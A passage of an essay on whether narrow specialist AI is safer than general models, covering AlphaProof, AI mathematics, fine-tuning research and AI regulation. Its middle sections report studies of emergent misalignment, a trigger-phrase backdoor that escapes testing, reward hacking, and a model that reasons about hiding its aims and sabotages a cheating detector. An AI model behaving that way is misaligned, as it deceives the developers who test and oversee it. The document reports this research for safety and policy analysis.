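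Benthall's argument has held up better for hardware than for algorithms. According to Decrypt, Google credited Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. But a limit on algorithmic improvement matters only if current algorithms are close to it, and AlphaEvolve found large efficiency gains in kernels that skilled engineers had already tuned. The learning rule from Oh and colleagues fits the argument even less well. It works rather like a better set of starting assumptions, and the evidence for it came from simulated games that the researchers could run as often as they liked, so more computing power could produce more data, as it can wherever a simulator exists.

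Benthall's point about data is stronger for AI systems that have to understand people or businesses, because a laboratory can't simulate them reliably. But the limits he describes apply to a system working alone. A company that owns a promising system can buy more chips and collect more data for it, as AI companies do.

### Is an AI researcher a safer thing to build?

Some people hope to build an expert AI researcher first, have it work out how to make general AI safe, and only then build general AI. They favor this order because an AI that only does research seems easier to control than one that does everything.

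Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, supports using AI for safety research but doubts this plan. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak (2025) argues that there won't be a gap between the arrival of an AI that is an expert researcher and the wide use of powerful agents, because AI improves unevenly and many companies and countries are using it at once. He expects that by the time a superhuman safety researcher exists, people will already depend on AI in places where it could do great harm.

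He also doubts that one brilliant idea would solve AI safety. He compares it to computer security, which needs many layers of protection that take years to install. Researchers knew in 1996 that MD5, a method for checking that data have not changed, had weaknesses. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020. An AI system that found a similar flaw, or its remedy, would not make organisations act any faster.

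Barak questions whether AI research is a narrow job. Governing intelligent systems is partly a social problem, so technical skill alone won't solve it. An AI doing this research also has to browse the web, use other people's data and install their software, all of which give attackers ways to interfere with it. He would always reserve a fixed and sufficiently large share of computing power for safety, rather than putting safety research first and useful products second.

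Events have strongly supported the objection about timing. By late 2026, companies were using the same families of models to choose experiments, write commercial software and attack simulated networks, and there was no period when AI could do research but not the other tasks. The hope could still be justified for a true specialist. But hardly anyone is building one, because a general model can already draw on the research literature and write code.

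Faraday, an agent from the start-up Inherent, is a partial exception. According to SnipVote's *Inherent, founded by DeepMind alumni, says its AI ‘teammate’ just outperformed Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch story, Inherent used reinforcement learning to improve how Faraday chooses experiments. The company says Faraday then beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at replicating research papers, although it runs on a fairly small model with 27 billion parameters. The comparison is Inherent's own, and replicating a known result is easier than finding a new one. Faraday is also built on a language model, so it is much less narrow than AlphaZero.

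A system that has no knowledge beyond AI research and designs a general agent is therefore still hypothetical. In one respect it would be safer than the general models that do this work now. A general model has a concept of a successor, so it could conceivably sabotage a safety test or try to pass on its own goals. The meta-network that Oh and colleagues trained could do neither, because it processes only records of games. But even without any sabotage, a narrow designer could still produce a dangerous agent if that agent scored well. Inspecting the designer would not reveal the danger, so developers would have to test the agent itself.

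## Has superhuman skill come from specialists or from general models?

Companies have mostly automated AI research with general models, even though a true specialist might have been safer in some respects. Mathematics is better for comparing the two, because developers have entered both kinds of system in the same competition. Mathematics should also favour specialists, since a computer can check a proof, failed attempts do little harm and the rules don't change.

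### AlphaProof at the 2024 Olympiad

AlphaProof is Google DeepMind's closest equivalent of AlphaZero for mathematics. It works in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs so exactly that a small program can check every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes proving as a one-player game. The position is a list of available facts and of goals still to prove. A move is a tactic, a short command that advances the proof by one step. The player loses one point for each tactic, so the shortest proof gets the best score.

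Some tactics split a goal into several parts, all of which need proofs. The score then depends only on the longest part:

$$G = -1 + \min(G_1, G_2, \dots, G_k)$$

$G$ is the score from the current position, and $G_1$ to $G_k$ are the scores of the parts. Splitting a goal into parts that need 2 and 8 tactics scores −9, while splitting it into two parts that need 5 each scores −6, although both proofs contain 11 tactics. Training therefore favours dividing a hard problem evenly.

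In AlphaProof, a network with 3 billion parameters proposes tactics and estimates how many steps remain in the proof, and a tree search tries out the tactics, much as in AlphaZero. AlphaZero started from random moves, but AlphaProof's network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematical text, then imitated about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean.

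AlphaProof also needed problems to practise on. Every game of chess starts from the same position, but mathematics has no such starting point, and people had written relatively few problems in Lean. A version of Gemini, Google's language model, translated about a million informally written problems into some 80 million formal ones. Many translations were inaccurate, but this did little harm, because AlphaProof could learn from trying to prove or disprove any well-formed statement. The main phase of training used as much computation as 4,000 of Google's AI chips can do in 20 days.

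In July 2024, DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils that has six problems worth seven points each. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate specialist, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Together they scored 28 out of 42. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that a gold medal required 29 points.

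Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, whereas AlphaProof took two to three days for each of its three solutions. It spent that time generating many variations of the problem, some easier and some more general, and training on them until it could solve the original. This method is powerful but takes an enormous amount of computation. On a set of university-level competition problems, AlphaProof solved 27.9% with two minutes of one chip's time per problem. It solved about twice as many, 56.1%, with an average of 500 chip-days per problem, which is 360,000 times as much computation.

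Even in 2024, the specialist was one part of a larger system that included people and a general model. Experts translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand. Four of the problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro suggest hundreds of possible answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

### General models catch up

A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points, enough for gold (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Both companies used general language models that read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the contestants' time limit. The AlphaProof paper, published in *Nature* that November, still described the Olympiad as out of reach for language models.

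Specialists had improved as well. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists several that work in Lean. Aristotle, from the start-up Harmonic, also reached gold standard at the 2025 Olympiad. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems on the 2025 Putnam, a hard American university competition, and AxiomProver solved all 12.

Numina-Lean-Agent, a general coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with added tools for working in Lean, also solved all 12. This is a closer comparison than the Olympiad because the general model matched the specialists while working in the same formal language.

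In July 2026, language models got perfect scores at the Olympiad. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that Huawei and RedNote, a Chinese social media company, each announced 42 out of 42, a score that only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. An investor tested four other systems on the problems and reported full marks for all of them. Three were general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI, and the fourth came from Axiom Math, the company behind AxiomProver. The competition had become too easy to show whether specialists or general models were better.

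| System | Kind | Task | Time used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | Two specialists, with help from Gemini | Olympiad | Up to three days per problem | 28 of 42 |
| Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's models, 2025 | General models | Olympiad | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | 35 of 42 each |
| RedNote's dots-note-3.0, 2026 | Language model | Olympiad | Within a set deadline | 42 of 42 |
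| Claude, 2026 | General model working with a mathematician | Riemann hypothesis | Under six weeks | Proved |

### From competitions to research

Research mathematics is a harder test because nobody knows in advance which ideas a solution will need. Hubert and colleagues acknowledged that AlphaProof worked with a fixed library of concepts and that research would require adding new ones.

The Riemann hypothesis states that all the important points where a certain function equals zero lie on a single line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes asking an unreleased version of Claude to prove it. Claude failed, but it raised the share of these points proven to be on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. In September, an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI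 claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that this was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved. AI then proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and human experts had worked through that proof by mid-October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he and Claude had found. It took them less than six weeks, according to 大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026). The article also reports that another mathematician released a draft proof of a broader version that day, after 12 years of work without AI. Within eight hours, someone used AI to find an error in the draft.

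Alpöge and Claude's proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separately written checkers had accepted it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports another full check, which found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

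The proof is hard to understand. A written version would run to about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Rubinstein's own 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, still includes 13 steps taken on trust.

The way Alpöge and Claude divided the work shows why breadth helped. Alpöge contributed an analogy with an older argument that had settled a simpler version of the problem. By his account, Claude then got ahead of him, working in areas of number theory that he hadn't mastered. A prover that could only choose the next tactic could not have discussed which analogy to try.

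This history isn't a controlled comparison, because the general models were newer than AlphaProof and probably far larger. Nobody has reported training a pure Lean specialist with as much computing power as a leading general model. The results show that superhuman mathematics did not require specialists, but they don't show how capable a well-funded specialist could have become.

Companies still use AlphaZero's approach when they train general models partly on problems that a computer can score, and Alpöge and Claude used the same proof checker that had scored AlphaProof. This combination of scored practice and broad knowledge is less reassuring than AlphaZero, because a model that learns mathematics this way has also been trained on text about banks, governments and computer security.

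### Where specialists still lead

Chess engines remain far ahead of general models playing unaided. In August 2025, Google's Kaggle platform held a chess tournament for eight general models, which OpenAI's o3 won. The former world champion Magnus Carlsen, who commentated on the final, guessed that o3 played at a rating of about 1,200, the level of a casual club player. Stockfish is above 3,500. The usual formula for the expected score of the weaker player is

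$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_{strong} - R_{weak})/400}}$$

where $R$ is each player's rating. A gap of 2,300 gives the weaker player fewer than two points in a million games. The formula isn't reliable for such large gaps, and newer models play better than o3 did, but they have a very long way to go. Go engines probably have at least as large a lead, since Go offers more moves at each turn and has left fewer written games for a language model to learn from.

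This lead matters less in practice because a general model with access to a computer can run Stockfish and copy its moves. For someone who needs both strong chess and an explanation of it, a general model that uses a specialist as a tool is better than either alone.

A specialist also leads in predicting protein structure, a more useful field. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a complicated shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. In a blind international test in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted shapes with a median score of 92.4 out of 100, roughly as accurate as laboratory measurement. A language model can explain what a protein does, but running AlphaFold would give its exact shape more reliably than asking the language model to predict it. DeepMind designed the network around the geometry of proteins and trained it on well over 100,000 structures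 that biologists had spent decades measuring.

Hurricane forecasting is similar. Google DeepMind's hurricane model learned from decades of weather records and past storms. In the 2025 Atlantic season, its five-day forecasts of a storm's position had less than half the average error of the main American physics-based model. The task requires no knowledge of language, and a language model has no obvious advantage when the input is a global grid of temperatures, pressures and winds.

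Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaFold and the hurricane model learned from records of what happened in the world, without self-play or choosing any actions. They are better examples than AlphaZero for the claim that specialists can be both very capable and harmless, because they don't plan at all. But they also suggest that AlphaZero's training method has produced fewer of today's leading specialists than its success in games might have led people to expect.

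Specialists tend to lead where the data are plentiful and unlike text and the task stays the same for years. Few jobs meet all three conditions. A company's legal department, for instance, works almost entirely in text and gets different questions every week.

### Why breadth paid off

Drexler's 2019 model of AI services suggested that developers would build a separate system for each kind of work. His report came out just before GPT-2 and largely did not account for how language models would make specialisation easier. Once a general model exists, adapting it to a new task usually takes very little work.

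Suppose that training a system from scratch for one task costs $C$. A general model costs a much larger sum $F$ to train, but adapting it to each task costs only $c$. For $n$ tasks, the general model is cheaper when

$$F + nc < nC, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad n > \frac{F}{C - c}$$

If each specialist costs $10 million, a general model costs $1 billion, and adapting it to each task costs $100,000, the general model is cheaper overall for 102 or more tasks, far fewer than the many thousands in the economy.

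This also changes how quickly automation could arrive. With separate specialists, each new field needs its own investment, and people have time to react to one before the next. With a general model, most of the spending comes first, and then many fields can become cheap to automate at about the same time. That strengthens the worry that new skills could develop faster than defences, but the original argument was about a training recipe that produces specialists one by one, not about a general model.

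Training a specialist can also fail for lack of data. For example, the few hundred thousand proof steps available in Lean were too few for AlphaProof to learn mathematics from. Hubert and colleagues call its earlier training on text and code an essential foundation for what followed. Skills learned from plentiful data carried over to a task with little data. Similarly, a model that has read about contracts in general can handle an unusual contract for which nobody could have collected a thousand examples. This is how Ngo's generalisation-based approach works in practice.

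General models are also more convenient for businesses and for people who want a single assistant. Even if specialists would do each job slightly better, the improvement might not justify finding, connecting and maintaining forty of them.

These pressures don't eliminate specialised systems, which can still be cheaper to run. Drexler has since argued that general models make it easier to provide many focused services. That seems right, and most people use language models for limited jobs. But he has also accepted that a single system can have broad skills more easily than he had expected, and that general agents may therefore be easier to build. A general model's focus then depends on how people use it, and its owner can change that use with a new instruction.

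### From tools to agents

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that there is also pressure towards agency. A tool AI only answers questions or makes predictions and leaves a person to decide what to do, while an agent AI chooses actions itself.

Part of the argument, which Scott Alexander also made, is that a system that leaves the acting to people will lose economically to one that acts. The more original part is that agents can also become better at thinking. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and where to use its computing power, while a pure tool has to work with whatever it receives. So developers who want only better predictions may still end up building an agent to make them.

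AlphaZero illustrates this, since much of its strength comes from choosing which positions to examine next. AlphaProof goes further by spending days on practice problems related to the one it has to solve. Both also show a limit to Branwen's argument, which is that the pressure he describes turns tools into agents but doesn't make narrow agents broad. The two systems make many choices about their own computation, but those choices all concern chess moves or proof steps.

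The economics of general models encourage developers to build broad systems, and the pressure to let those systems act on their own pushes developers towards general agents. Bengio and colleagues observed in 2025 that the leading AI companies were increasingly trying to build such agents. Developers could resist by keeping a person in charge of important actions, and many customers in medicine or law would probably pay for that. Resisting is much harder for a company acting alone in a field where speed decides who wins.

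### Does training on one task make a general model a specialist?

A company can fine-tune a general model, which means training it further on a single job. A language model fine-tuned to write code can usually still discuss medicine, and it still has the knowledge of people and computers that AlphaZero lacks. It may look like a specialist because its owner sells it for coding and tests it only on that.

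Narrow training can also change how such a model behaves elsewhere. Betley and colleagues found this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI.

Betley and colleagues then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. In some answers it said that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave dangerous advice to users who had said only that they were bored. The researchers had chosen the eight questions partly because they produced striking answers, so 20% overstates how often this would happen in ordinary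 use. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

In one control, training on secure code did not produce the effect, so code itself wasn't responsible. In another, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. Training on those examples didn't produce the effect either. The flaws in the code were identical, so the effect apparently depended on what the examples implied about the assistant. An assistant is acting badly if it secretly gives people unsafe code, but not if they asked for it for a lesson.

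In a further experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a request contained a particular trigger phrase. The model again gave hostile answers to the unrelated questions when the phrase was present, but almost never gave misaligned answers without it. A developer who didn't know the phrase could test such a model thoroughly and find nothing wrong.

The effect varies greatly between models. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a smaller open model specialised in code, gave misaligned answers about 5% of the time, and GPT-4o mini almost never did. In the version of the study that *Nature* published in 2026, the newer GPT-4.1 did so about 50% of the time. This is some evidence that more capable models generalise more strongly from bad examples, but a handful of models is too few to establish a trend.

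### Learning to cheat

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a more realistic version of the insecure-code experiment in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues). The earlier experiment could seem artificial because nobody would deliberately sell a model trained to write insecure code. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task. For example, a model might make its program exit early so that the tests record a pass.

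The researchers gave a partly trained language model documents that described such tricks. They then trained it on programming tasks that Anthropic had used to train Claude, choosing ones where the tricks would work. The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also got worse on every measure of misalignment, although nobody had trained it to behave in those ways. In half of its responses to a simple question about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims. When the researchers asked it to work on the code of a safety project, it tried to sabotage a tool for detecting cheating in 12% of cases.

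The set-up made cheating more likely, so the study doesn't show how often this happens by accident. But the tasks were real, and the sabotage was not part of the training and did not improve the training score. The sabotage resembles the tampering by language models that were losing at chess, but it is more worrying because the chess tampering served the goal the models were given.

After ordinary safety training, the model behaved well in conversations like those used in the training, but remained misaligned in some tasks where it acted as an agent. Inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting, worked much better. The model still cheated nearly all the time, but its misaligned behaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. This probably works for the same reason as the security class in Betley and colleagues' control, which is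 that cheating with permission doesn't imply anything bad about the cheater.

Research on causes supports this explanation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., OpenAI, 2025) compared the internal activity of models before and after harmful fine-tuning. It identified a pattern that was most active when a model read quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern made an aligned model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples also reversed most of the misalignment. These results suggest that developers who check for this problem can detect and correct it.

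In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues asked why the harm spreads. They tried to train a model to give bad medical advice while behaving normally on everything else. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't work. They succeeded only by penalising any change in the model's behaviour outside medicine. The general solution, roughly "give bad advice", fitted the training examples with a smaller change to the network than the solution limited to medicine. So a developer who wants to change a model's behaviour in only one field may have to enforce that limit during training.

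A developer could instead distil the skill into a new, smaller system, as Bengio and colleagues suggest, but distillation can transfer other traits too. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a model favour owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained another copy of the original model on those lists. The copy came to favour owls as well. The effect disappeared when the two models came from different original networks, which suggests that a specialist is safer if its developers start from a fresh network and restrict what it learns.

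None of this could happen to AlphaZero, because it has no concept of a dishonest assistant to imitate. If DeepMind had trained it on bad chess moves, it would just have played bad chess. The argument that specialists are safe depends on their knowing nothing about the world outside their task, and fine-tuning doesn't remove that knowledge from a general model. A medical assistant built on a leading language model therefore needs the same safety testing as that model, including tests unrelated to medicine.

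### Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build a single "superlearner" by reinforcement learning, without human data. This would be a general agent trained by a method similar to AlphaZero's.

Silver objects that language models depend on what people already know. They learn first from human writing and then partly from human ratings of their answers. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, illustrates the problem with a move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert commentators thought the move was a mistake, but it turned out to be key to winning the game. If those experts had rated AlphaGo's moves during training, they might have taught it not to play that one.

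This is a good argument against relying on human ratings, but a weaker argument against using human knowledge. The proof checker that scored AlphaProof would have accepted a strange proof as readily as a familiar one, even though the system had started with 300 billion tokens of human text and code. Silver was one of AlphaProof's authors. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis supports the same conclusion, since it drew on a huge body of existing mathematics and still reached something no person had found. A superlearner would have to rediscover much of that mathematics or do without it.

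Investors have nevertheless given Silver's company, Ineffable, $1.1 billion to try. The April 2026 round, led by Sequoia and Lightspeed Ventures, was the largest first funding round ever for a European start-up. Google Cloud later agreed to supply computing power. In September, Kahn reported that six people had joined as cofounders, four of them from Google DeepMind. One cofounder, Junhyuk Oh, led the work in which a machine discovered a better learning rule for Atari games. Kahn takes this as a sign that Ineffable will also try to automate research on its own training methods.

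Kahn's two reports cover the company's aims, money and staff, but not how it plans to keep a superlearner under control. At first, such a system might be as ignorant of people as AlphaZero is, and safe for the same reason. But no one could rely on that ignorance for long, because its developers want it to keep learning until it understands everything, including people, computers and the company that can switch it off.

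Training without human data would have mixed effects on safety. A superlearner could not pick up the role of a villain from human writing, which seems to be how emergent misalignment works in language models, but it could not pick up the role of a decent person either. Its developers would have to teach it how to treat people through rewards alone, and they would have to do so before it had learned enough to see what it could gain by misleading them.

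## Do rules for AI treat specialists differently?

Ineffable wants to build a general agent with methods like those behind AlphaZero, but most rules for AI are written on the assumption that a general system looks like a language model. Specialists get much less attention in these rules. That is a mistake if the training method itself is dangerous, because governments should then watch who can run it, on what tasks and with how much computing power, even when every product is narrow. If takeover requires a general agent, governments can concentrate on general systems and leave most specialists to the ordinary law on cars, medicines and crime.

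### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre mostly takes the second view. He argues that the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he would reserve the strictest rules for that combination. He counts a system as highly autonomous if it can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. A highly general system has a wide scope, does tasks that nobody deliberately trained it for and can learn new ones. A highly intelligent system matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

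| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Guaranteed limits on risk, an off switch that nobody can remove, and more |
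| RT-4 | Above either computing cap | Ban | Ban |

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that the risk of major harm is below a set level. RT-3 would work like a ban for now, though it is not formally one. Developers would have to show that the system is controllable and aligned with human values, and nobody knows how to guarantee that.

The caps are $10^{27}$ floating-point operations (FLOP, basic steps of computer arithmetic) for training a model and $10^{20}$ FLOP per second for running it. When Aguirre proposed them in March 2025, no system's training had used that much computation. The ban on exceeding the caps would last until countries agreed to lift it.

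Because regulation is slow, Aguirre would change liability law first. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would have to pay for any harm, even if they had been careful, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was narrow, weak, passive, small or guaranteed to be safe, which would give companies a financial reason to build specialists.

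Aguirre warns that specialists are not inherently safe just because they are tools. He compares a chainsaw, which can kill its user but won't pursue anyone, with a pet tiger. He also warns that greatly increasing one of the three properties tends to increase the others.

### Five systems in his scheme

The table below uses Aguirre's own examples where he gives them and his definitions elsewhere.

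| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go program | Weak: it acts only on a board | Weak | Strong | RT-1 |
| AlphaFold | Weak | Weak | Strong | RT-1 |
| Hacking specialist | Strong | Weak | Strong | RT-2 |
| General assistant, 2023 (GPT-4) | Weak | Strong | Weak | RT-1 |
| General assistant, late 2026 | Strong | Strong | Strong | RT-3 |

The late-2026 assistant is in RT-3 even if its owner uses it only to answer questions, because anyone with access could easily use it as an agent.

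Assigning tiers by counting properties works well for the assistants but badly for biology. A program that designs viruses would be in the same tier as a Go program, since both are expert, narrow and passive. Aguirre suggests in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier. That is sensible, but it adds a second test, based on what the system is for. The same test could also move the hacking specialist to a higher tier.

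Aguirre rates MuZero as strong in generality, although each MuZero network plays only one game. His rating fits the training method but not the trained network. If regulators rated the method, a chess network trained with it would be in RT-2 and need registration, which seems excessive. If they rated the network, the rating wouldn't reflect how easily its owner could train another one for hacking.

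### What the law covers in Europe

The European Union's AI Act puts special duties on providers of general-purpose models, which Article 3(63) defines partly by their "significant generality". Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably qualifies if its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. But a model that meets these criteria is still exempt if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model trained with less compute counts if it is unusually general.

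The guidelines give several examples of specialist models that fall outside the rules. One plays chess or video games, another predicts the weather and a third transcribes speech. Each took $10^{24}$ FLOP to train, ten times the threshold.

AlphaProof would be a harder case if Google sold it in Europe. Its main training used about as much computation as 4,000 chips can do in 20 days. If each chip did $10^{14}$ operations a second, the total would be

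$$4{,}000 \times 20 \times 86{,}400 \times 10^{14} \approx 7 \times 10^{23}$$

AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, and the Commission counts code as text, so AlphaProof would pass the first test. But it would probably still be exempt because it can only do mathematics. A specialist that only writes code for breaking into computers could also be exempt for being limited to one kind of task, however good it was at that task.

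The Act has a stricter category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if it was trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. A narrow hacking model could not be in this category, however much damage it could do, because it is not general-purpose.

Other parts of the AI Act can still apply to specialists in Europe, because they ban some uses of AI and regulate high-risk ones, though military AI is exempt. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice ultimately decides what the Act means. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has enforced the duties on general-purpose models, including with fines, since August 2026.

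According to the FAQ, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. This spares thousands of small firms a lot of paperwork. But Betley and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour on questions unrelated to the training by fine-tuning it on only 6,000 examples, so the amount of computation is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning has changed a model.

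### What the law covers in the United States

*California SB 53* (2025) applies only to general models. Section 22757.11 defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model whose training took more than $10^{26}$ operations. Developers of frontier models must publish information about each new model and report serious safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

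SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Its examples include expert help in making a biological weapon and a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight. A specialist could do either, but its developer would have no duties under the law. The legislature recognised that smaller models might become dangerous and need further laws, but it mentioned only foundation models. From 2027, a state department will review the law's definitions every year, also with the aim of covering foundation models at the frontier.

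A superlearner like the one Ineffable plans might also fall outside SB 53, despite being general. If it learned only from its own experience in simulators, a lawyer could argue that nobody had trained it on a broad data set. The European definition handles this case better, because it depends mainly on what a model can do.

An earlier American rule did single out one kind of specialist. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set a general reporting threshold of $10^{26}$ computing operations (Federal Register, 2023, Section 4.2(b)). The threshold was a thousand times lower, at $10^{23}$, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The developer of a model above its threshold would have had to tell the government about the model's training, its security and the results of its safety tests, but would not have needed permission to continue.

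The duty to report applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as trained on broad data and useful in many contexts. A model trained almost entirely on DNA hardly fits that definition, but the threshold was clearly meant for such models. It is the best precedent for a rule that depends on a specialist's field.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 uses the same $10^{26}$ threshold (DLA Piper, 2025) but omits the lower one for biology.

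### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose much tighter limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published Yudkowsky's essay on AlphaGo Zero. Their draft agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training above $10^{24}$ FLOP. Training between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The agreement explicitly counts self-play as training.

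The draft agreement's purpose is to stop superintelligence, but its limits apply to narrow systems by default. If a company trained a chess program with slightly more than $10^{24}$ FLOP, the European Commission would treat the program as a harmless specialist. Under the draft agreement, however, the company would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence and would need an exemption. Article IV allows exemptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the agreement's technical body considers safe, and these can permit training above the ban's compute threshold.

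The MIRI draft reverses the burden of proof in the European rules. Europe's rules for general models don't cover a narrow system unless it turns out to be general, while the MIRI draft treats a large training run as suspect until officials accept that it is safe. The MIRI approach is harder to evade but would burden honest developers of specialists more.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on AI algorithms. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After five years, a system that now takes $10^{24}$ FLOP would take only

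$$\frac{10^{24}}{3^5} \approx 4 \times 10^{21}$$

which is too little even to need approval. They hope to restrict only research that leads towards superintelligence and to spare narrow AI. That would be difficult for research on training recipes. The learning rule that Oh and colleagues discovered plays video games, but part of its interest is that it might train other things.

### Recipe, model, computing power or use?

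Rules that depend on how general a model is don't cover a specialist that is dangerous because of its field, or the training method that could soon produce another. Regulators could try to close these two gaps by targeting something other than the model.

| Target | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | MIRI's limits on research | Can't recall what is already public |
| Model | AI Act, SB 53 | Misses narrow but dangerous systems |
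| Computing power | Aguirre's caps | Misses small specialists |
| Use | Criminal law, checks on DNA orders | Often comes after the harm |

Laws can do little to restrict knowledge of a training method once its developers have published it. DeepMind described AlphaZero in enough detail for volunteers to build Leela Chess Zero. The MIRI draft proposes a cleverer approach, a list of approved techniques. Anyone training above $10^{22}$ FLOP could use only methods on the list, and inspectors would read the code to check. The public could still know about a dangerous method, but nobody could legally run it on a large scale without approval.

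Computing caps limit every use of a training method, whatever the field, so regulators don't have to decide whether a system is general or guess what it will be able to do. Aguirre adds that chips are much easier to control than software, because only a few companies make them and software costs almost nothing to copy.

Specialists can take too little computation to train for these thresholds to catch them. According to Aguirre, AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. If GPT-4 took roughly $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, a common outside estimate, AlphaFold took about $2 \times 10^{20}$. Even twenty times that would be below every threshold in this section, including the one for biology in the revoked order. Scher and colleagues would allow people to keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips without monitoring, and those chips could do even that larger amount of computation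 in a few days. Caps low enough to stop such a specialist would also stop much ordinary science.

Caps work better against a specialist distilled from a large general model. Aguirre would count the large model's training as part of the small one's, so the developer couldn't avoid the cap just by making the final system smaller. Caps would also limit automated research into new recipes if finding a better one required training thousands of systems.

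The last reply is that existing law already covers many harmful uses. Breaking into a bank's computers is a crime whether the attacker uses a specialist model, a general model or neither. Aguirre would likewise leave self-driving cars under existing rules. Relying on existing law avoids having to decide what counts as general, and it's probably enough for harms that are small or reversible. It is much weaker against an engineered epidemic, because punishment would come after people had died, and a hostile government might never face a court. Aguirre thinks liability is the wrong tool for preventing large-scale risks.

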